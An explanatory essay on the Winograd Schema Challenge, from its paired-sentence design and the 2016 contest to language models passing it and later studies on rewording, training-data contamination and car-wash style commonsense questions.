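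Some schemas also depend on the reader's culture. In one, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader has to say who is hurt or who is ungrateful. The schema may not work as well in a country where college is nearly free.

### Why the sentences come in pairs

Any single sentence may contain an accidental clue. In ordinary English text, for example, an ambiguous pronoun refers more often to the subject of the preceding sentence than to its object, so a program could do fairly well by always choosing the subject. But this rule gives the same answer for both sentences in a schema, so one answer must be wrong.

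In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. The table compares three methods that involve no understanding.

| Method | "Too large" (the trophy) | "Too small" (the suitcase) | Sentences right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the nearer noun | suitcase, wrong | suitcase, right | 50% | 0% |
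| Always pick the first noun | trophy, right | trophy, wrong | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin each time | right half the time | right half the time | 50% | 25% |

The score for pairs distinguishes these methods, but the score for single sentences doesn't. If a program gets a share *a* of the sentences right, the share of pairs it gets entirely right is between 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*. It is lowest when every mistake falls in a different pair, and highest when the mistakes fall two to a pair. A program that gets 90% of the sentences right therefore gets between 80% and 90% of the pairs right, while one that gets 60% of the sentences right could get between 20% and 60% of the pairs. This means pair scores are most informative when a program is only somewhat better than guessing.

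Under Levesque's rules, a program would be scored on one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, not on the pair as a whole. This still limits the nearer-noun rule to an expected score of 50%. If both sentences were shown, a program that knew their answers had to differ could guess one, infer the other, and get half of the pairs completely right.

Pairing two sentences removes only the clues in the words they share. A program can still get both sentences right by associating "fast" with racecars and "slow" with school buses, because that clue is in the word that changes. The schema writers had to rely on their own judgement to keep such clues out.

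### Three schemas an hour

The designers first thought schemas would be easy to write. Davis wrote most of the public collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month, and found he could produce three an hour, "rarely fewer, almost never more".

English pronouns follow rules that go beyond grammar and that nobody fully understands. Suppose a text says that Barbara has two sons but Ann has no children, and then continues, "Her children are in elementary school." The children can only be Barbara's, but readers habitually attach a pronoun to the person just mentioned, so they first take "her" to mean Ann and then wonder what has gone wrong. The writer of a schema has to avoid this problem in both of its sentences, which differ by only a word or two.

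Often only one sentence of a pair worked. If Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner, "he" is Bill. Levesque and colleagues then needed a word that would make Frank the winner. "Pleased" fails because Frank might be pleased for Bill. They eventually made Bill a longtime rival, with Frank feeling "vindicated" or "crushed". In another attempt, Tom's books were full of mistakes, some of which were quite foolish or quite worthless. It failed because people talk about foolish mistakes much more than foolish books, and Davis found no way to fix this.

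The public collection grew to about 150 schemas. The standard version has 285 individual sentences, and many researchers use only the first 273 to compare their results with older ones. In 2015, Davis wrote another 60 schemas, which the organisers kept secret for a contest.

A set this small can't cover common sense. The designers had hoped to write separate groups of schemas on topics such as physical or social reasoning, but finding any schemas that worked was already hard. Kocijan and colleagues note that only one schema in the collection deals with what people know about other people's beliefs, and that the set includes almost nothing about farming or needlework.

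### When a hundred questions are enough

Trichelair and colleagues also complained that the set was too small, calculating that the best of ten programs guessing at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%.

The designers replied that they had never meant to measure small differences. People get about 95% of the schemas right, while programs in 2011 got little more than 50%. On 100 questions, a program with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so it will nearly always score between 40% and 60%. A program with a true accuracy of 95% would have less than a one in 10^36 chance of scoring 50% or lower.

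The reply is sound if the aim is to distinguish guessing from human performance. It doesn't help with a program that scores 90%, because the standard error is then 3 points and the program could easily be as good as people or clearly worse. A hundred questions were enough in 2011 only because the programs were so bad. A larger sample also doesn't help if all the questions share the same flaw.

The designers provided no training set because they wanted to test programs said to work out pronouns in general, and saw no point in training a program on schemas in particular.

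### Preparing the contest

Nuance Communications, a speech software company, sponsored a contest and offered a $25,000 prize. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz scheduled it for February 2016 but allowed that nobody might enter. It took place that July in New York, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

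The contest was to have two rounds. Since schemas took a lot of work to write, the organisers saved them for the second round and used ordinary pronoun problems in the first. They took most of these from published texts, especially children's books, and edited many of them. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". The program has to identify "it" as the donkey, the leg or the wart.

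Such problems are much easier to find than schemas are to write. They also come from the kind of text that programs must handle in practice, and can involve subtler knowledge. In a problem from the novel *All-of-a-Kind Family*, Mama sits down beside Sarah, and "she" strokes "her" hair and lets the child weep. Knowing something about how people comfort a child helps a reader tell who is stroking whose hair. But these problems have no partner sentence, so word order might give the answer away.

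The organisers first tested their material on people. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 people, mostly computer science students at New York University, gave the intended answer 91% of the time. Two thirds of them weren't native English speakers. In an earlier study by David Bender, 403 people recruited online scored 92.1%.

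The same trial shows how hard it was to meet the sixth condition. Nine people answered each half of 89 new schemas. In 27 of the schemas, at least two of the nine missed the intended answer on one half or the other, and on three of the sentences, most of the nine missed it. The organisers chose 60 schemas and 60 pronoun problems on which people agreed strongly. For the chosen pronoun problems, 96.75% of the answers had been right, but this figure is inflated because the organisers picked the problems partly on the basis of those answers.

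### The results

Four teams entered six programs. To reach the second round and have a chance at the prize, a program had to score at least 90% and come close to the human score. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, gives two sets of scores for Quan Liu's programs because unexpected punctuation in the input files had spoiled a handful of questions.

| Entry | Right out of 60, as run | Score as run | Score with corrected input |
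|---|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu, program 2 | 29 | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| Quan Liu, program 3 | 27 | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Quan Liu, program 1 | 28 | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Nicos Isaak | 29 | 48.3% | |
| Patrick Dhondt | 27 | 45.0% | |
| Denis Robert | 19 | 31.7% | |

This is why some accounts give a best score of 48% and others 58%. Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that random guessing would have scored 44%. The figure is below 50% because some problems had three or more possible answers.

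A score of 58% means 35 right answers, where guessing would give about 26. A single program that guessed would do that well only about 2% of the time, but the best of six guessing programs would do so about 10% of the time, so even the winning score is only moderate evidence of any ability. None of the programs came near 90%, and the organisers never held the second round, so the contest didn't include a test on Winograd schemas.

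### Why the hand-built programs failed

Liu's programs used neural networks. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge, and Kocijan and colleagues say that their builders had put in only what the published examples required. This approach can fail on other questions. For example, a programmer could write a rule that if A doesn't fit in B because something is too large, that thing is A. The rule answers the trophy question and also works for a quart of milk and a bottle, but it doesn't help with the question about a donkey with a wart, which requires a fact about wishes.

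Each new problem tended to need a fact that nobody had entered, and the published examples gave little idea of which facts would come up next. Programs that collected their knowledge automatically also had to extract the relevant relations from the sentence first. Because the two sentences in a schema are almost identical, a small error at that stage could make the problem unsolvable.

The builders had entered very little explicit knowledge, so the approach might still work with more. A person who knew only the facts behind a hundred example sentences would also do badly. But the projects that led to Aristo had tried to enter enough knowledge by hand and failed.

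### Hofstadter's warning

Several people had warned the designers that a program might pass without common sense. Douglas Hofstadter, who had once expected that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess, wrote to Davis on 5 February 2011. He liked Winograd's sentences but thought it misleading to treat one type of example, out of thousands, as the crux of the matter. He predicted that a prize would attract "very smart engineering types" looking for clever tricks. They would find new brute-force methods for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

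Others made similar points. In April 2011 the language researcher Eduard Hovy told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve this sort of problem. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing the test would be enough to convince them that a program was intelligent. In 2013 Ortiz and others suggested making programs explain their answers.

Levesque also worried about tricks, and in *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014) he asked what we can conclude when "cheap tricks" can produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. He and his colleagues went ahead with the challenge because they believed their design ruled out such tricks. They wrote that it was "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could reverse the answer in Winograd's example. They could think of no explanation for people's success except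 background knowledge, and they expected a machine to need it too.

They also didn't want to exclude any method in advance. If statistics over large amounts of text worked better than explicit knowledge, they wrote, "so be it", although they thought statistics with no knowledge or reasoning behind them would go against the spirit of the test. They didn't require explanations because nobody had a clear way to mark them. Marking explanations would also have brought back the expert judges the test was meant to avoid.

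Some of the designers' hopes were more about research than measurement. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis (2015) wrote that the best outcome would be for AI researchers to see the limits of learning from text and return to the basic problems of common sense. Morgenstern and colleagues expected a winning program to help with translation, planning and understanding stories. For these purposes, the test didn't have to be a perfect measure, as long as trying to pass it led people to build the right things.

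Language models were scoring around 90% on the schemas by late 2019. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped design the test, concluded that Hofstadter and the others had been right. Kocijan fits Hovy's description, since he was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance.

But Hofstadter was only partly right about how it would happen. The people who tailored their programs to the example sentences in 2016 mostly failed. The programs that succeeded did use brute force, in the form of enormous amounts of text and computation. They also had some extra training on pronoun questions, but they were built on general-purpose language models. A method that works on many tasks is harder to dismiss as a trick for one type of sentence, even if it falls short of understanding.

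### A forecast about the next two years

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that mentions a forecast about the schemas (MIRI, *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). He recalls a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years.

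After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot wouldn't empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, where "we recently had a result that was in the 50, 60% range", and said that "we will not get 80, 90%" in two years, whatever techniques people used.

Yudkowsky doesn't name the conference, but he gives enough detail to date it roughly. The recent result sounds like the 58% from July 2016, and he wrote in October 2017 that the forecaster had about a year left, so the two years must have ended in late 2018 or early 2019. The best score on the standard 273 sentences was still 72.5% in May 2019, and a program first got close to 90% on a related set of schemas that June. The forecast was therefore correct, by a margin of perhaps half a year.

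Yudkowsky thought the forecaster might already be nervous, because a paper from soon after the panel reported up to 70%. He wasn't sure it was the breakthrough he remembered. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the history by Kocijan and colleagues, in which nobody did much better than chance until 2019, so it may come from a different or easier set of sentences. The forecaster's starting point was doubtful too, because if he had the contest result in mind, it came from pronoun problems, and nobody had yet tried the contest's programs on its schemas.

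The essay uses the story to argue that experts who confidently put human-level AI decades away have no detailed model of progress behind their confidence. The silence is weak evidence for this, because it is hard to choose on the spot the least impressive thing one is very sure won't happen, and a careful person might well stop to think. The record of the schemas supports a narrower point. Someone who followed the field closely could correctly predict that programs would not reach 80% within two years, but that prediction gave no hint that they would pass that score within months of the deadline.

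## How language models passed the Winograd schemas, and what follow-up tests found

In November 2019 a language model answered 90.1% of the 273 standard Winograd sentences correctly, about as many as people do. The best program in the 2016 contest had scored 58% on ordinary pronoun problems. The new model was trained to predict missing words in a huge amount of text and then trained on tens of thousands of similar questions, without being given a list of facts about trophies, suitcases or city councils.

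### Choosing between two sentences

A language model estimates how likely each next word is, and a program can use those estimates to decide what a pronoun refers to. The program replaces the pronoun with each of the two candidates in turn and picks the sentence the model rates as more probable.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Both versions of the trophy sentence begin "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the", so only the remaining words can make their probabilities differ. The probabilities below are invented.

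| Ending | Candidate | "is too" | Last word | All multiplied | Without the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trophy is too large | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| suitcase is too large | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| trophy is too small | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| suitcase is too small | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.113 |

If the program multiplies the probabilities of all the words, it picks the suitcase both times, because "suitcase" was the more likely word before the model got to "large" or "small". In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le found that the program does better if it leaves out the candidate's own probability and compares only the probabilities of the words that follow. It then correctly picks the trophy for "large" and the suitcase for "small".

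With BERT, one of the models behind Aristo, a program can simply hide the pronoun and compare how well each candidate fits the gap.

Neither procedure contains a rule about sizes. The model may have learned something equivalent from its training text, since "large" has to become more likely after "trophy" when the trophy doesn't fit. Or it may have learned something cruder that happens to give the same answers. The score would be the same in either case.

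### From 57% to 90%

The table shows how scores rose on the 273 sentences, using figures that Kocijan and colleagues collected.

| Year | Program | Extra training on pronoun questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and web searches (Emami and colleagues) | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT (Kocijan's program) | Yes | 72.5% |
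| November 2019 | RoBERTa (Sakaguchi and colleagues) | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

Quan Liu's program from the 2016 contest got only 52.8% on these sentences. Another program by Liu and colleagues scored 70% in 2017, but on a hand-picked subset. This may be the result Yudkowsky remembered.

Kocijan's program scored only slightly higher than GPT-2, but it shows what fine-tuning could add. Another team used the same model, BERT, without fine-tuning and got 60.3%, though it also extracted the answers differently. Kocijan fine-tuned BERT on practice questions made automatically from Wikipedia, and then on 1,322 easier pronoun questions. Six of the 1,322 were near-copies of sentences in the test, and Kocijan and colleagues advise removing them before training.

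The score jumped to 90.1% partly because RoBERTa was a better model than BERT and partly because it was fine-tuned on WinoGrande, a new collection of about 44,000 questions. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. GPT-3 did nearly as well the next year without such fine-tuning, but it had about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa. So fine-tuning was not essential for a high score, at least in a large enough model.

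The format of the questions mattered too. In 2018 GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, included Winograd sentences as true-or-false questions, such as whether it follows that the demonstrators feared violence. Programs built on BERT did no better on these than they would have by always giving the more common answer. Kocijan found that a model did much better once he turned them back into a choice between two candidates, though any reader would regard the two formats as the same question.

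RoBERTa got 246 of the 273 sentences right (90.1%), with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The human score usually cited is 92.1%, measured on 143 of the schemas. One paper gives a human score of 86.5% on all 273 but doesn't describe the testing. By either figure, the model scored too close to people for the test to distinguish between them.

### Word associations and extra practice

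Schemas were supposed to be "Google-proof", but Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%) were not. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs but hardly ever about repairing trees. In another, Joe sells his house, buys a new one and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. Google's result count was 481,000 for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house".

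These sentences can explain only a small part of the result. A program that got all 37 right by association and guessed at the others would score about 57%. Even if RoBERTa got all 37 right by association, it still got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates wherever a sentence allowed it. Swapping Bill and Frank in the sentence about the winner changes the right answer but makes the sentence no harder for a person. The language models of 2018 did worse after the swaps, which suggests they relied partly on the names or their order.

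In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt the progress. First, scoring was lax, because most researchers gave credit for single sentences instead of requiring correct answers to both sentences in a pair. Second, clues remained in the sentences despite efforts to remove them. Third, models could pick up the necessary knowledge and reasoning from large sets of practice questions, so a high score might reflect that practice rather than knowledge they already had. When Elazar's team corrected for these problems, scores dropped significantly. Without the practice, and with credit only for complete pairs, the popular models they tested did no better than guessing.

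This is a much more serious objection than the 37 sentences, but it doesn't apply to every model. Kocijan and colleagues note that the analysis doesn't cover more recent systems that succeed without such practice. Fine-tuning can't easily explain GPT-3's 88.3%, though it may have seen some of the sentences in its training text.

### WinoGrande

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande because programs were passing the original test without showing much common sense elsewhere. The team paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to write the questions. Each writer got a randomly chosen topic from a how-to website to keep the sentences varied. Writers were also told to avoid word associations that would give away the answer. Other workers then checked that the sentences were easy for people. Each sentence has a blank instead of a pronoun, with two options for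 filling it.

Sakaguchi's team then filtered the questions by computer. They used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers to predict the answer from those numbers. A question that more than 75% of the classifiers got right probably contained a shortcut, such as the link between advanced rock climbing and being strong. The team discarded the easiest of these and repeated the process until 12,282 questions remained.

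The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, which undid part of Levesque's design. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions had no partner.

Many sentences also broke Levesque's other conditions. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the reader has to say which of them has had terrible nerves. In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the reader has to say whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square". A third, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard for people to follow.

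People score 94% on WinoGrande. RoBERTa scored 79.1% in 2019, and by 2021 UNICORN, which had trained on WinoGrande and several other sets of everyday questions, scored about 91%. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% when given only a few examples, Google's Gemma 2 scored 83.7%, and Meta's largest Llama 2 model scored 80.2%. The last three models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are little guide to how the leading models of 2026 would do. UNICORN beat GPT-4, a far more capable model, which suggests that practice on similar questions can help more on this test than general ability does.

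### The same questions in other words

In *WinoWhat* (2025), Gevers, De Marez and colleagues reworded WinoGrande's public questions so that the blank always came last. For instance, the trophy sentence could become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the one that is too large is the ___." Language models drafted the new versions, and the researchers picked the best ones, often correcting them. They also dropped 82 questions that were ungrammatical or too easy to answer by association.

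All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the reworded questions. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%. Since random guessing would score 50%, that is a drop from 0.56 to 0.40 on the rescaled measure. Accuracy fell for all five kinds of knowledge that the researchers distinguished, including physical and social knowledge.

A model that had memorised the original sentences would probably do worse on new versions, so Gevers and colleagues searched the public training text of two model families for the questions. The text for Meta's first Llama models contained 22 of the 1,267 questions, copied from academic papers, but the models did not do significantly better on those 22. The text for the other family, Pythia, contained none of the questions, yet the largest Pythia model still fell from 63% to 52% on the new versions.

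The researchers also took 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public, and 100 of the original Winograd sentences, many of which appear widely on the web. One common collection of training text contains 58% of the Winograd sentences. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Questions | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, public questions | 69% | 59% | 9 points |
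| WinoGrande, questions with secret answers | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Original Winograd sentences | 82% | 58% | 24 points |

On WinoGrande, the drop was the same whether or not the answers were public, so memorisation probably isn't the main reason for it. The drop was more than twice as large on Levesque's original schemas, and memorisation is a likely explanation for the difference. Much of these models' apparent skill on the original schemas disappeared when the wording changed.

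However, the rewording also changed how the researchers scored the answers. For the original questions, they compared the probabilities of the words after the blank, as Trinh and Le had done. The reworded questions end with the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. In the worked example, counting the candidate's own probability produced the wrong answer for "large". Gevers and colleagues consider the new measure fairer because it depends only on the context, and they think it may account for some of the drop. A human score on the reworded questions would help, but the study doesn't include one. Three people did judge a sample of 100 reworded questions, and all three accepted 85 of them.

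### Near-copies in the training data

Training data may contain a test problem in different words, and a search for exact copies will miss this kind of contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such near-copies in the public training data of Olmo 3, an AI2 language model. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the rest.

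Researchers found near-copies of at least 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which contains competitive programming tasks, and of every problem in MBPP, which contains basic Python exercises. The filters AI companies describe in their publications removed few of these copies. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces copies, and all the filters together caught 0.6% of the MBPP copies.

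To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a mixture that included near-copies of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. They used four near-copies of each puzzle per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. On the other half of the puzzles, which had no near-copies in the mixture, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. In a separate experiment with a larger share of copies, Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on unseen MuSR puzzles but not at all on a different set of detective stories.

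The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at one benchmark but not at the wider skill. The evidence is mixed, though. Olmo 3 was already near chance on the detective stories, so that test might have missed a real improvement. Near-copies of logic puzzles hardly helped, but near-copies of MBPP problems also raised Olmo's score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%. That looks like ordinary learning, since people learn to program by practising MBPP exercises such as flattening nested lists.

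Spiesberger and colleagues didn't look for copies of Winograd schemas. Near-copies seem likely, since the trophy sentence alone has appeared in hundreds of articles. But it is hard to say what counts as a near-copy. A novel might say that a sofa won't go through a door because it is too wide. That sentence contains much the same problem as a schema, and reading sentences like it is one way to learn that large things don't fit into small spaces.

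### Impossible and merely unlikely events

The designers of the schemas tried to prevent models from using word associations to find the answer. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) made those associations favour the wrong answer. They gave 35 language models pairs of sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". The first event is unlikely but possible, while the second is impossible, even though "brake" is closely associated with "car". A model was right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

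Each kind of comparison used 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. The scores below are for the second-largest Pythia model, and all the examples complete the sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the...".

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Model gives the possible one the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (unrelated) | 99% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (related) | 93% |
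| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 75% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 71% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 28% |

In the hardest comparison, no model beat chance in either language, and most did worse than chance. Larger models had no advantage. The smallest Pythia model, with about a five-hundredth as many parameters, scored 30%. The larger Pythia models did not improve with further training, though they did on the other comparisons.

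These results matter for the Winograd scores because programs answered the schemas by comparing probabilities in the same way. A model can give the right candidate a higher probability because it has learned how the world works, or because the right words often appear together. When Michaelov and colleagues tested cases where world knowledge and word association conflicted, the models usually followed the association.

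These results are weaker evidence that the models lack the knowledge. A model gives a word a high probability if people are likely to write it, and sentences about cures mention medication far more often than guests. Human readers also anticipate related words, even impossible ones. In an earlier study, people who read about waiting in a long ____ at an art museum anticipated "painting" more than "toothbrush", though neither makes sense. The comparison measured only predictions and gave no accuracy score for people, who had rated the impossible sentences less plausible. All 35 models had been trained only to predict text, so the results don't show what a chat assistant would answer if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

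### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking. A company then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time. The question is much like those Davis proposed in 2015, because it depends on a fact too obvious to mention, that the car has to be at the car wash.

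*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a right answer can have more than one explanation. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get a car washed, a model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it favours driving whatever the errand. Distinguishing the two requires a second question in which walking is right, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card.

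The researchers first tested seven models at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model's answer depended on where the car had to be, the distance wouldn't matter. But in all seven, the preference for driving rose with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Six favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but it had an unusually weak preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

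The researchers then wrote 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a few words, much like a Winograd schema. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the best choice, because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch. Volunteers agreed on the best choice in every version before the researchers tested any models. The researchers then asked each of ten models every question seven times. In the table, "cautious option" means the choice that the hidden obstacle calls for.

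| Answers by | Cautious option when needed | Cautious option when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the volunteers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek's older R1 may have done so too, given sampling error. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same volunteers' ratings decided which scenarios went into the test. A test with only the first kind of question would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, and would not have shown that it chose the cautious option in nearly a fifth of the cases that didn't call for it.

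The original mistake was still common in other models. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of its answers to such questions, where an object has to be at the destination. Telling models to think step by step, or to list the necessary conditions first, hardly helped. Of twelve combinations of model and instruction, only one clearly improved the difference in the last column, by 0.04.

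These results are for models available in July 2026. Some had largely overcome the car-wash failure, though the question's fame online may have helped them. Li and colleagues think that scoring both versions of a question reduces this problem, because a model that has only learned to answer "drive" will lose marks on the gift-card version.

### The designers' verdict

Kocijan and colleagues, who include the designers Davis and Morgenstern, conclude that the test was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. The designers had expected that a program that passed would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could act intelligently in general. They now consider both expectations false.

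They blame the failure partly on the assumption that a program would need the same knowledge as a person, and partly on how little of everyday life the schemas covered. They add that a program can often learn to pass an easily marked test without much skill in the subject.

They find this defeat more sobering than those in chess and Go because, they say, nobody believed those games were essential to intelligence, whereas nearly everyone can work out what a pronoun refers to. Newell, Simon and Hofstadter had expected more of chess than this account suggests, but it does explain why the designers hoped pronouns would be a better test of intelligence.

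Something that doesn't fit into a box won't fit into a smaller one, and a person can use that fact to understand a story, load a van or program a robot to load it. A model may be able to use what it has learned to choose between "trophy" and "suitcase" in a Winograd schema but not to do any of those other tasks. The schemas can't detect this limitation because they test only one use of the fact. They also don't cover all pronouns. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", for example, "they" refers to people the sentence never mentions.

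Kocijan and colleagues also cite tests in which models that chose the right answer often failed to pick the correct explanation for it. For future tests, they suggest asking open questions about a long document or having the program carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions.

But language models now do these things. A current chat assistant can explain in a few sentences why the trophy must be what is too large, answer questions about a hundred-page document, and write a program from a description. The models Kocijan and colleagues had in mind, such as GPT-3, did this badly or not at all. ChatGPT had only just come out when they wrote that there was little evidence of consistent common sense in language models.

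Language models have commented sensibly on chess games that they played terribly, so an explanation proves less than it seems to. Kocijan and colleagues admit that if they had required explanations, they would probably now be writing about how hard they are to mark. Open-ended questions and new tasks provide better evidence, because a model can't get them right by choosing between two words.

The earlier verdict that passing the schemas is weak evidence of common sense looks even stronger now, because models that had averaged 82% fell to 58% on the reworded questions. The judgement that machines don't have much common sense has held up poorly. It relied on the mistakes of systems that are now several years old, and at least one model has since matched people on the paired everyday questions, where a lucky habit is less likely to produce a good score than it was on the schemas.

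The question about containers is still open, because those scenarios only involve a choice between two actions. A direct test would check whether the same model uses one fact, such as that a wardrobe is too tall for a particular van, to resolve a pronoun, plan a move and notice the mistake in somebody else's plan.
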